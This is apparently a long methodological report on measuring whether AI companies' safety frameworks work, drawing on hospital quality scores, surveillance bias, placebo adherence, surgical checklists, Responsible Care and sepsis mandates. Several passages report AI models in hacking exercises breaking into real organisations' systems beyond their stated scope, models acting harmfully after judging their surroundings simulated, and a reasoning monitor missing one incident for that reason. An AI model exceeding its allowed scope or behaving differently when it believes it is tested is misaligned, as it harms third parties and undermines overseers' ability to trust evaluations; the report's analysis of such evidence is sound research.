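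AI safety tests can have the same weakness. After its security incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that models could complete only by attacking systems outside its stated scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 per cent. By the formula above, a dozen runs of each model would be enough to detect this difference. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real situations. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The lower rate may mean that the newer models are safer, but the test cannot show how they would behave if they believed the targets were real.

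### How well hospitals' guideline scores predicted deaths

A fidelity score is a surrogate when someone uses it as evidence of safety. American hospitals have reported similar scores for years, such as the share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on arrival. Clinical trials support most of these treatments, so hospitals with higher scores ought to have lower death rates.

Hospitals with higher quality scores have lower death rates, but only slightly. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared scores at 962 hospitals with deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, after adjusting for differences between patients. Together, the scores explained 6 per cent of the variation in death rates between hospitals. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) used data from 3,657 hospitals to compare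 those at the 25th and 75th percentiles of performance. For heart attacks, the higher-scoring hospitals had 30-day death rates 0.6 percentage points lower. For heart failure, the differences in death rates were 0.2 points or less.

Ashish Jha and colleagues found a more favourable result, with high scores going with 7 to 15 per cent lower odds of death for each of three conditions, as the Commonwealth Fund (2007) reports. The studies conflict less than they seem, because one measures a relative difference and the other an absolute one. If 16 per cent of patients would otherwise die, cutting the odds by 7 to 15 per cent saves one or two patients in every hundred. That benefit is well worth having, but the difference is too small to identify a safe hospital from its score.

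Even this modest association may not come from the treatments that the scores measure. In *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) used clinical studies to calculate how much the measured treatments should reduce deaths. For most of the heart attack measures, the observed gap in deaths between high- and low-scoring hospitals was three times larger than the treatments could explain. High-scoring hospitals were evidently also better in unmeasured ways, and a hospital that raised its score by giving more aspirin would not necessarily gain those other strengths. Similarly, an AI company with a high fidelity score may be safer because it employs careful engineers, in which case a rival that copied its paperwork would gain much less than a comparison of the two companies suggests.

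Sepsis care provides a test of what happens to patients when authorities push compliance scores up. In late 2015, American hospitals had to start reporting how often they gave a prescribed bundle of tests and treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle Performance Measure and Outcomes* found death rates of 20.3 per cent before the change and 20.4 per cent after it. After adjustment, the odds of death were 6 per cent lower, but the confidence interval ran from 30 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher, so the study could have missed a real benefit.

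Patients who receive the full bundle tend to survive more often. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* reports that 11.9 per cent of these patients died in hospital, compared with 16.1 per cent of the others. These figures are not adjusted for how ill the patients were, and straightforward cases are probably easier to treat with the full bundle, so confounding could explain some or all of the gap.

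### Why hospitals that test more record more blood clots

Counting harm directly avoids the problems of surrogates but introduces surveillance bias, in which those who look harder for harm tend to record more of it. For example, many blood clots after surgery cause no symptoms, so doctors find them only if they order a scan.

In *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) studied 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 American hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often each one scanned for clots.

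| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans | about 16 | about 8 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, helps to explain the difference. The hospitals that scanned most did five times as many scans but found fewer than three times as many clots, so they found fewer clots per scan. If they had scanned more only because their patients had more clots, each scan should have found about as many as elsewhere. The study relied on insurance claims, which describe patients only roughly, so sicker patients may still account for part of the gap.

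The bias was large enough to make good hospitals look worse than others. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3) but recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients, against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might have chosen one that rarely checked for clots.

Studies of patients with severe brain injuries show a similar pattern. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports clots in 5.5 per cent of patients where doctors scanned only when they suspected a clot. The figure was 15.1 per cent in a group scanned on the seventh day and 20.7 per cent in one scanned twice a week. The last two figures each come from a single group of patients, so other differences between the groups may contribute.

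Counting only severe events reduces the bias, since people tend to notice those anyway. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared sixteen studies in which doctors scanned different shares of patients for lung clots. The share scanned accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in how many clots of any size they found, but only 14 per cent of the variation for larger clots, which could easily be chance.

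The same bias could make a successful safety framework look harmful. Suppose a company has ten incidents a year and notices two of them. It adopts a framework that halves the number of incidents and raises the share it notices to 80 per cent. The true number falls from ten to five, while the recorded number rises from two to four.

### The 2026 test incidents as data

Several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, with no internet access. By September, Anthropic had reported four such incidents, Google three and Meta one, all in exercises run with the same testing company, Irregular.

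Anthropic searched for incidents involving its own models after OpenAI disclosed in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, and Anthropic later described two more searches.

| Stage | Transcripts searched | Incidents known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | No dedicated search | 0 |
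| July | 141,006 | 3 |
| August, a set missed in July | Number not given | 4 |
| Wider search | 481 million | 4 |

The count rose from zero to four entirely because of searching, since the incidents had already happened. It then stayed at four despite a far larger search, which suggests that Anthropic had found most of the serious cases. This isn't proof, because a method that caught only half of such incidents would still have caught all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

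Google and Meta, by contrast, confirmed their incidents after press reports. Irregular said it had notified the relevant companies in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google confirmed its three incidents, which dated from May, on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Meta confirmed its incident on 6 August and promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Neither company's reported statement includes the number of transcripts it searched.

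We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic's models were four times as dangerous as Meta's. Anthropic may have had more incidents, run more tests or searched harder. The eight incidents are also poor evidence of eight separate failures in company safety practice, because Irregular told Axios that the same security issues contributed to the Google incidents and those at other companies.

Counting only severe events would help less here than it does with blood clots, because a serious intrusion can go unnoticed, while a large clot in the lungs is usually noticed. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, even though in one incident the model had obtained several hundred rows of a company's data.

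A new reporting process can also raise the number of recorded incidents. OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents in September as it introduced a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If that process works, OpenAI will probably record more incidents next year, and a researcher who compares the two years needs to know when the process changed.

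Researchers who use public databases also have to deal with inconsistent units of counting. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which has AI-generated summaries, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers intrusions at three organisations in one entry. Meta's single incident seems to have two entries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to another company's internal systems. Counting each entry as one incident would give Meta twice as many as Anthropic.

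Anthropic's total also depends on definitions. Its four incidents involved seven runs, because four of the runs attacked the same company. The total leaves out an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Researchers should settle these definitions before counting and publish how much they searched alongside every total.

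### Four candidate outcomes

The outcomes below are common enough to study in only a few companies, or could be with better data. A company could improve its figure on any of them without becoming safer.

| Outcome | What it captures | How a company could game it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance of safeguards to independent attack | Whether protections hold under pressure | Hire weak attackers, give them little time, or block only their known methods | Outside testers and the company |
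| Time from release to published evaluation | Whether outsiders get results while they are still useful | Publish a thin report on launch day, or call the launch a preview | Anyone |
| Incidents per unit of use | Actual harm and near misses | Search less, define incidents narrowly, or pad the measure of use | The company, sometimes its suppliers and victims |
| Security test results | Whether an intruder could steal a model, or a model could get out | Leave weak systems out of the test, or warn staff that it is coming | The company and the testers it hires |

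Resistance to attack is the best main outcome for misuse, because it is the last step before harm and researchers can run as many attempts as they need. Telling a 50 per cent success rate from a 25 per cent one takes about 55 independent attempts on each company's safeguards. The same attackers should test every company in the same month with the same time limit, because attack methods improve and safeguards tested last year would score better than equally strong ones tested now. The attackers should also record how many harmless requests each model refuses, since a company could otherwise get a perfect score by blocking every question about biology.

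This outcome does not cover a model that misbehaves without any attacker, so that danger needs a separate test. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But its new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. An outside tester could repeat the exercise at several companies, using cases that none of the companies had seen.

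Time to publication is the easiest outcome to collect and the least informative about harm. An average delay also leaves out models whose reports never appear. If a company releases ten models, publishes evaluations of two on launch day and never reports on the other eight, the average delay among its published reports is zero days. The share of models with a report within 30 days is 20 per cent, which describes the company's reporting much more fairly. Where possible, the researcher should also record when employees and launch partners first used each model, so that a company can't shorten the measured delay by postponing the official release.

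Incidents per unit of use come closest to what the public cares about, but the rate depends heavily on the unit. Three incidents in Anthropic's first 141,006 transcripts is about two per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than one per 100 million. The lower rate does not reflect an improvement in safety. The first denominator is more meaningful because it counts only runs in which the model could have reached the internet. For a fair comparison, companies would have to apply the same search to the same kind of run, and an outside reviewer would have to check a sample.

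Security tests can show whether defences work without waiting for a real theft. Companies have good reason to keep the details private, but they could safely publish whether the testers reached their target and how long staff took to notice them. Time to detection is also useful for real incidents. Anthropic found its April intrusion after about three months and its January intrusion after about seven, and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long companies took. This measure is also subject to surveillance bias, because a company that starts searching old records will find old incidents, which will raise its average detection time at first. Researchers can avoid this by using only incidents that began after the search was in place.

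A study that tracks all four outcomes should name the main one before collecting data. If frameworks had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, there would be about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one would show a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level, and a company could publicise only that result.

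## Why adopters and non-adopters cannot simply be compared

Companies choose whether to adopt a safety framework, and those that do probably differed from the rest beforehand. So even if researchers agreed on an outcome, counted it the same way everywhere, and found far fewer incidents among adopters, the frameworks might have had no effect.

### A useless framework that appears to work

In a hypothetical group of twenty companies, ten are careful and have two incidents a year each, and ten are careless and have six each. Eight of the careful companies and two of the careless ones adopt a framework that has no effect, so every company has the same number of incidents as before.

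| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8, with 16 incidents | 2, with 12 incidents | 2.8 |
| Non-adopters | 2, with 4 incidents | 8, with 48 incidents | 5.2 |

Adopters have 46 per cent fewer incidents entirely because of which companies chose to adopt. A larger study wouldn't help, because with 2,000 companies in the same proportions the gap would still be 46 per cent, and a significance test would only make the researcher more confident in it.

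Comparing careful companies only with other careful companies would remove the false benefit, because careful adopters and careful non-adopters both average two incidents. But nobody can observe carefulness directly, so a researcher would have to rely on some sign of it, such as the size of a company's safety team. If the sign classified 80 per cent of both adopters and non-adopters correctly, then among companies that look careful, adopters would average 2.2 incidents and non-adopters 4.0. Among companies that look careless, the averages would be 4.0 and 5.8. The gap in each group would still be about 1.8 incidents, compared with 2.4 before the adjustment, so using the sign would remove only about a quarter of the false benefit.

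### Patients who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project produced a real example of this result. It enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and randomly assigned them to one of five drug treatments or a placebo. One of the drugs, clofibrate, was meant to improve their blood fats. Overall, it did not significantly change the death rate.

Clofibrate looked much better among men who actually took it. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reports that 15.0 per cent of the men who took at least 80 per cent of their clofibrate died within five years, compared with 24.6 per cent of those who took less. This gap is not evidence that the drug worked, because the placebo group had a similar one, with 15.1 per cent and 28.2 per cent. Men who faithfully took a pill with no active ingredient were 46 per cent less likely to die than those who did not, the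 same false benefit as in the invented example.

Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start made little difference. The men had also already been screened for reliability, since nobody could join the trial without taking at least 80 per cent of their placebo doses for two months.

A later trial of aspirin showed the same pattern. Among people who took their pills unreliably, about 22 per cent died in both the aspirin and placebo groups. Among those who took them reliably, 6.1 per cent died on aspirin and 5.1 per cent on placebo. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study linking reliable pill-taking to fewer road and workplace accidents. A heart drug is unlikely to prevent car crashes, so people who take their pills as instructed may be more careful in general. The cause can also run the other way, because people whose health is failing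 may stop taking their pills.

A high fidelity score at an AI company, like a high guideline score at a hospital, may reflect careful staff who would have prevented the same incidents anyway. A company that is losing safety staff or racing a rival may skip tests and also have more incidents, and the missed tests would then be as much a result of its troubles as a cause. High fidelity could therefore go with fewer incidents even if the framework had no effect.

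More detailed statistical adjustment may account for much of the gap in deaths between good and poor placebo-takers, which researchers cited for decades as evidence that no adjustment could make the two groups comparable. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) used records from visits every four months to adjust for changes in each man's health and habits during the trial, as well as for his condition at the start. The gap shrank to between −0.7 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method. These estimates are imprecise. The main one was almost exactly zero, but its confidence interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, so it could not exclude a gap as large as the original.

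Adjustment can work, but here it required medical examinations of 2,787 men every four months. There are only about twenty frontier AI companies, and nobody examines them that regularly. The trial's conclusion about clofibrate did not depend on such adjustments, because its main comparison included everyone assigned to each group, regardless of what they took.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and across Ontario

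The World Health Organization's surgical checklist appeared very effective in its first large study, but the results of a much larger one were disappointing. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when a whole province adopted checklists, mostly a Canadian version. Both studies compared operations before and after the change.

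| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| How hospitals introduced it | With a local leader, management support and visits from the researchers | As the province prepared to publish each hospital's compliance |

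The death rate in Ontario fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. The adjusted odds of death were 9 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. This interval rules out the average reduction of more than 40 per cent found in earlier studies, but it is compatible with a useful benefit. If the fall was real and due to the checklist, the checklist saved about 64 lives in three months.

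Poor fidelity could explain much of the difference between the studies. By their own count, Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but the province did not require formal team training. In an editorial published with the study, the Harvard patient safety researcher Leape doubted such figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). The gap between recorded and observed checks in the study of children's operations supports his doubt. If Ontario's teams were marking checks as done without doing them, the province tested the effect of telling hospitals to use the checklist and learned little about the checklist itself.

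The pilot hospitals may also have improved for reasons other than the checklist. Their staff knew they were part of a study, and the researchers had told each local leader where the hospital was falling short. Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer in the operating room did not account for the fall in complications, but people can feel watched throughout a study even when no observer is present.

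Results from one of the pilot hospitals are especially hard to interpret. Complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent after the checklist was introduced, but the hospital's teams had carried out all six measured safety steps in 94.1 per cent of operations before it and did so in 94.2 per cent after it. Those six steps can't have caused the improvement. The team introductions and briefings might have, since nobody could measure how often they took place, but so might extra attention or luck.

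Urbach and colleagues also suspect publication bias, because a hospital whose results improve is more likely to write them up. Of 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If only the six hospitals that improved had published, readers would have seen six studies in which the checklist appeared to work.

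Enthusiastic hospitals might also use a checklist better than reluctant ones. Urbach and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared early and late adopters. However, 37 of the 101 hospitals started in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began, so the start date may be a poor measure of a hospital's enthusiasm.

Poor fidelity and an exaggerated early result may both have contributed to the difference in results, but neither study shows how much. Anyone who studies AI frameworks will face the same uncertainty if volunteers do well and companies that adopt under legal pressure do not. The law might have led companies to produce documents without changing their practices, or the volunteers might already have been safer before they adopted the framework.

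### Why complete checklists go with survival

Records from a Dutch hospital seemed to offer a way to separate these explanations, because researchers there noted how fully teams completed each checklist. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams completed all of it in only 39 per cent of operations. Urbach and colleagues report the odds of death in each group, relative to patients treated before the checklist.

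| Checklist | Odds of death compared with before |
|---|---|
| Fully completed | 77% lower |
| Partly completed | 16% higher (not significant) |
| Not completed | 57% higher |

The last row casts doubt on what looks like strong evidence that fidelity saves lives. Patients whose teams ignored the checklist were treated much as patients had been before it existed, so their chances should have been about the same. They did worse, most likely because they were sicker to begin with. Urbach and colleagues think selection bias probably explains much of the apparent harm from an incomplete checklist. If the sickest patients were concentrated in that group, the group with complete checklists must have been healthier than average.

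Completed surgical checklists could be associated with fewer deaths even if the checklists don't prevent any. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery has less time to go through a list than a team doing a planned hip replacement. A patient who dies during the operation never reaches the final checks, so the death causes the incomplete checklist. Well-organised teams may both complete checklists and operate better.

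The same things can happen with AI releases. A company is more likely to complete every step of its framework for a minor update than for a major model it is rushing out to match a rival. If it withdraws a model after a serious incident, staff may never carry out the reviews scheduled for later. A researcher who compared complete and incomplete releases would find more incidents among the incomplete ones, even if none of the missing steps would have prevented anything.

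### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The closest industrial parallel to AI safety frameworks is probably Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical manufacturers set up in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The manufacturers' trade association required its members to adopt six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. Companies also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

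King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

In one study, companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join a voluntary program, as were large companies, well-known ones and those in dirtier parts of the industry. A heavy polluter has more to gain from a good reputation and from other members' advice.

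Members of Responsible Care then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. There is therefore stronger evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

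A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look much better, because toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the industry's long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, average toxic air pollution per worker fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000 at plants owned by Responsible Care members and by 2.6 per cent a year at other plants. Over the ten years, those rates amount to falls of about 70 and 23 per cent. The advantage disappeared when they compared members' plants with similar plants and corrected for self-selection.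 In some versions of the analysis, membership raised this kind of pollution by 7 to 9 per cent.

The study made the correction using influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other. That assumption would be much harder to defend for an AI company, whose models share staff, code and safeguards.

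Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that nobody could know in advance which way self-selection would bias the results. A simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was if companies joined because they found it hard to cut pollution, and better if they joined because they were going to cut it anyway. Their estimates suggest that the first kind of company predominated, yet they still found no benefit from the programme.

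The industry answered in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. This defended the new scheme but did not dispute the results of the old one. From 2005, all participants needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so the earlier findings do not show whether Responsible Care works today. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes rely on clear, impartial compliance checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

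Many AI frameworks resemble the old Responsible Care program, since companies set their own thresholds and mostly judge their own compliance. This resemblance is a reason to doubt that adoption alone will improve safety, but it is weaker evidence about frameworks with outside audits or legal penalties. The chemical studies were also possible only because the law required companies to keep an up-to-date public record of emissions from nearly every plant, and AI researchers have no comparable record.

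### What the White House scores can and cannot tell us

Wang and colleagues used public documents to score companies against the White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September.

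These gaps are nearly the same finding, because the first seven signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37 per cent, below the average of the companies that signed later. One company is weak evidence, but these scores show no sign that signing early mattered apart from Forum membership.

Every member outscored every non-member. If membership had nothing to do with the scores, the odds against this would be about 8,000 to one, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. At least five other explanations remain.

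| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Members already did these things | Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices were a better match for the commitments | Nobody scored the companies before they signed |
| Members have more resources | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can afford large safety teams | Apple came last, while OpenAI and Anthropic beat much larger companies |
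| Members publish more | Companies generally needed a public document to earn a point | Nobody has checked the same items inside the companies |
| The commitments suit members better | Some of the other companies mostly don't develop models | Cohere and Stability AI do, and scored only 43 and 37 per cent |
| Membership improves practice | The Forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments | The keenest companies may have been the ones that joined |

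Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself. One item gave companies a point for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and most that earned it did so through the Frontier Model Forum. If all six members earned it, the item accounts for about three of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The default points for watermarking narrow the gap, which would be 37 points without the four watermarking items.

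The Forum's four founders averaged 78 per cent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later, scored 67 per cent each. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, but they could equally have been the companies that cared most about safety, or about being seen to care.

Prior practice and a habit of publishing seem the most likely explanations for most of the gap. The founders set up the Forum in the same month they signed the commitments, so both decisions probably came from an existing interest in the subject. In any case, the scores cannot show what signing achieved, because all sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues compared had signed, and nobody applied the same criteria to companies that had made no promises.

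### When the riskiest companies adopt first

Self-selection can also hide a real benefit, because the companies with the most dangerous products may have the most reason to adopt, as in the chemical industry. The Seoul commitments and laws such as California's are aimed at developers of the most capable models.

If the first example is reversed, an effective framework can appear harmful. Without a framework, ten companies with very capable models would each have six incidents a year, and ten with weaker models would each have two. Eight of the first group and two of the second adopt a framework that prevents a quarter of adopters' incidents. Adopters then average 3.9 incidents and non-adopters 2.8, so the framework appears to raise incidents by 39 per cent. Even if it prevented half of adopters' incidents, they would average 2.6, and the framework would appear to reduce incidents by only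 7 per cent.

Using the hacking incidents of 2026 as an outcome would create a similar problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whose models broke into real systems, all had frameworks. But they also had models capable of breaking in, ran tests that gave those models the opportunity, and in some cases searched their records for intrusions, so it would be wrong to conclude that frameworks cause break-ins.

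The same company can be both careful and risky, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Anthropic, for example, publishes more about safety than most of its rivals and also builds some of the most capable models. The biases from carefulness and from risk might roughly cancel out, but a researcher cannot know whether they do. A finding of no difference therefore deserves as much suspicion as a finding of a large difference.

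### When non-adopters copy adopters

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would give the wrong answer if one group's behaviour affected the other's, even if the groups had been identical at the start. This problem is called spillover, and King and Lenox found a possible case of it. After Responsible Care began, non-members began reducing their emissions faster, while members continued at much the same pace. One interpretation is that the programme drew public attention to companies that had not joined. If so, its main benefit came from the companies that the study used for comparison.

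Suppose twenty identical AI companies have six incidents a year each. Ten adopt a framework that halves their incidents to three each. The other ten copy some of its safeguards, which reduces their incidents to an average of 4.5. The framework has prevented 45 incidents a year, 30 among adopters and 15 among non-adopters. But a researcher who compares the two groups would find a difference of 1.5 incidents per company and conclude that the framework prevented only 15 incidents across the ten adopters. If the non-adopters had copied every safeguard, the researcher would find no difference, even though the framework would have prevented 60 incidents.

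AI companies can copy one another easily, because their frameworks are public and staff move between companies. The Seoul and Chinese commitments share wording, which suggests that some copying happens. Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 may have been imitation or its own judgement, and nobody has measured how much of any company's safety practice comes from its rivals. Bad practice can spread in the same way. GovAI's researchers feared this when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

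Misuse can also move from one company to another, which makes a framework look better than it is. Suppose adopters and non-adopters each have five cases of misuse a year. The adopters strengthen their safeguards, and the people behind two of their five cases switch to a non-adopter's model. Adopters now have three cases and non-adopters seven, so adopters appear 57 per cent safer, although the total is still ten and the public is no safer.

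## Study designs for estimating the effect with few companies

If companies differed before any of them adopted a framework, researchers can learn more from how much each one changed afterwards than from its final state. Health researchers have several study designs that use this idea, but all of them need either more organisations or longer records than AI researchers have.

| Design | What it compares | What the researcher must assume | Data it needs |
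|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Results after a change with the continuation of the earlier trend | Nothing else altered the trend at the same time | Many regular measurements before and after |
| Difference-in-differences | The change among adopters with the change among others | Without the framework, both groups would have changed equally | The same measure in both groups, before and after |
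| Staggered adoption | Companies that have adopted with companies that have not yet done so | The order of adoption is unrelated to how risk was changing | Adoption dates spread over several years |
| Synthetic control | One adopter with a weighted mix of non-adopters that matched it beforehand | The mix would have gone on matching | A long history and several comparable non-adopters |
| Dose-response within a company | Times or teams with high fidelity with those with low fidelity | Whatever changed fidelity did not also change the outcome | Repeated fidelity scores and enough incidents |

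### New York's sepsis rules

In 2013 New York began requiring its hospitals to follow protocols for treating sepsis. Kahn (2019), in *Association Between State Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In hospital Mortality*, compared in-hospital mortality in New York after the change with the trend in states without such rules. The comparison states were Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *New York’s sepsis protocols lower death rates, according to JAMA study*. The sample covered 1,012,410 admissions to 509 hospitals (Physician's Weekly, 2019).

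The table shows unadjusted death rates. The earlier rates are calculated from the declines reported in ContagionLive's *New York State Sepsis Regulations Cut Mortality Rates*.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 26.3% | 22.0% | 4.3 points |
| Four other states | 22.0% | 19.1% | 2.9 points |
| **Difference between the falls** | | | **1.4 points** |

Deaths also fell in the states without rules, so about two thirds of New York's 4.3-point improvement would probably have happened anyway. A researcher who looked only at New York would have credited the rules with all of it. *Decoding Sepsis* cites a result of this kind, a fall of 4.4 points across 183 New York hospitals. After adjusting for differences in patients and for earlier trends, Kahn estimated that New York's death rate was 3.2 points lower than expected by the tenth quarter (confidence interval 1.0 to 5.4).

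The simple calculation assumes that, without the rules, New York's death rate would have fallen by as many percentage points as the other states' did. Nobody can test this, and New York started from a higher rate, so it may have had more room to improve. If its rate without the rules had instead fallen by the same proportion as elsewhere (13 per cent), it would have reached 22.8 per cent, and the estimated benefit would be 0.8 points rather than 1.4. Kahn also cites the different starting rates as a reason to doubt that other states would get the same result.

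AI companies differ from one another much more than these states do. Suppose a framework has no effect, and incidents double at every company as models become more capable, from 10 to 20 a year at each adopter and from 2 to 4 at each non-adopter. Comparing the absolute increases would wrongly suggest that the framework added eight incidents a year at each adopter, while comparing the proportional increases would show no effect. A researcher would have to choose between these scales before seeing the data, with little evidence about which one is right.

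### Extending an earlier trend

When everyone adopts at once, there is no comparison group, so researchers have to compare later outcomes with the earlier trend. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* did this for the national sepsis measure of 2015, using eight quarters of data on each side of the change. The death rate showed neither a sudden step nor a change in its trend. The odds of death changed by a factor of 1.00 per quarter relative to the earlier trend, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

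No AI company has eight comparable quarters from before it adopted a framework. Anthropic wrote its first one in 2023, when language models were, in its words, "essentially chat interfaces". Models now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, so even a complete and accurate record of incidents from 2022 would be a poor basis for predicting the number in 2026.

Researchers can strengthen this design by subtracting a wider trend. In *The German Quality Network Sepsis*, Schwarzkopf, Rüddel and colleagues (2022) studied 74 hospitals that had volunteered for a programme to improve sepsis care. They subtracted the national death rate from each hospital's rate for each month, so that changes affecting all of Germany would cancel out. Deaths at the participating hospitals fell from 43.5 to 42.7 per cent, but this fall was no better than the national trend.

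Schwarzkopf and colleagues also surveyed the programme's leaders at each hospital, whose answers help to explain the result. Most hospitals had not managed to set up continuous quality management or better ways to recognise and treat sepsis, and more than three quarters of the leaders blamed a lack of time. The only compulsory part of the programme was measuring and publishing results. The study is therefore good evidence that joining a voluntary network achieved little, but it is a weak test of the care that the network recommended.

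### Staggered adoption and synthetic controls

Companies published their frameworks at different times, so a researcher might compare early adopters with later ones. Hospitals in the study by Schwarzkopf and colleagues also joined at different times, 46 in April 2016 and 28 later. The researchers dropped a planned difference-in-differences analysis so they could include every hospital.

Early adopters can be misleading comparisons for later ones if a framework's benefit grows with time. Suppose a framework prevents one incident in its first year and three in its second. Company A adopts in 2024 and company B in 2025. Between those years, B's incidents fall by one, but A's fall by two because its benefit grows from one to three. A researcher who uses A as the comparison would conclude that B's framework caused an extra incident.

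The usual approach is to compare each adopter only with companies that have not adopted yet. This allows only about three months to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI first published its own that December. Companies that still have no framework, such as Mistral and Alibaba, differ from both in too many other ways to be good comparisons.

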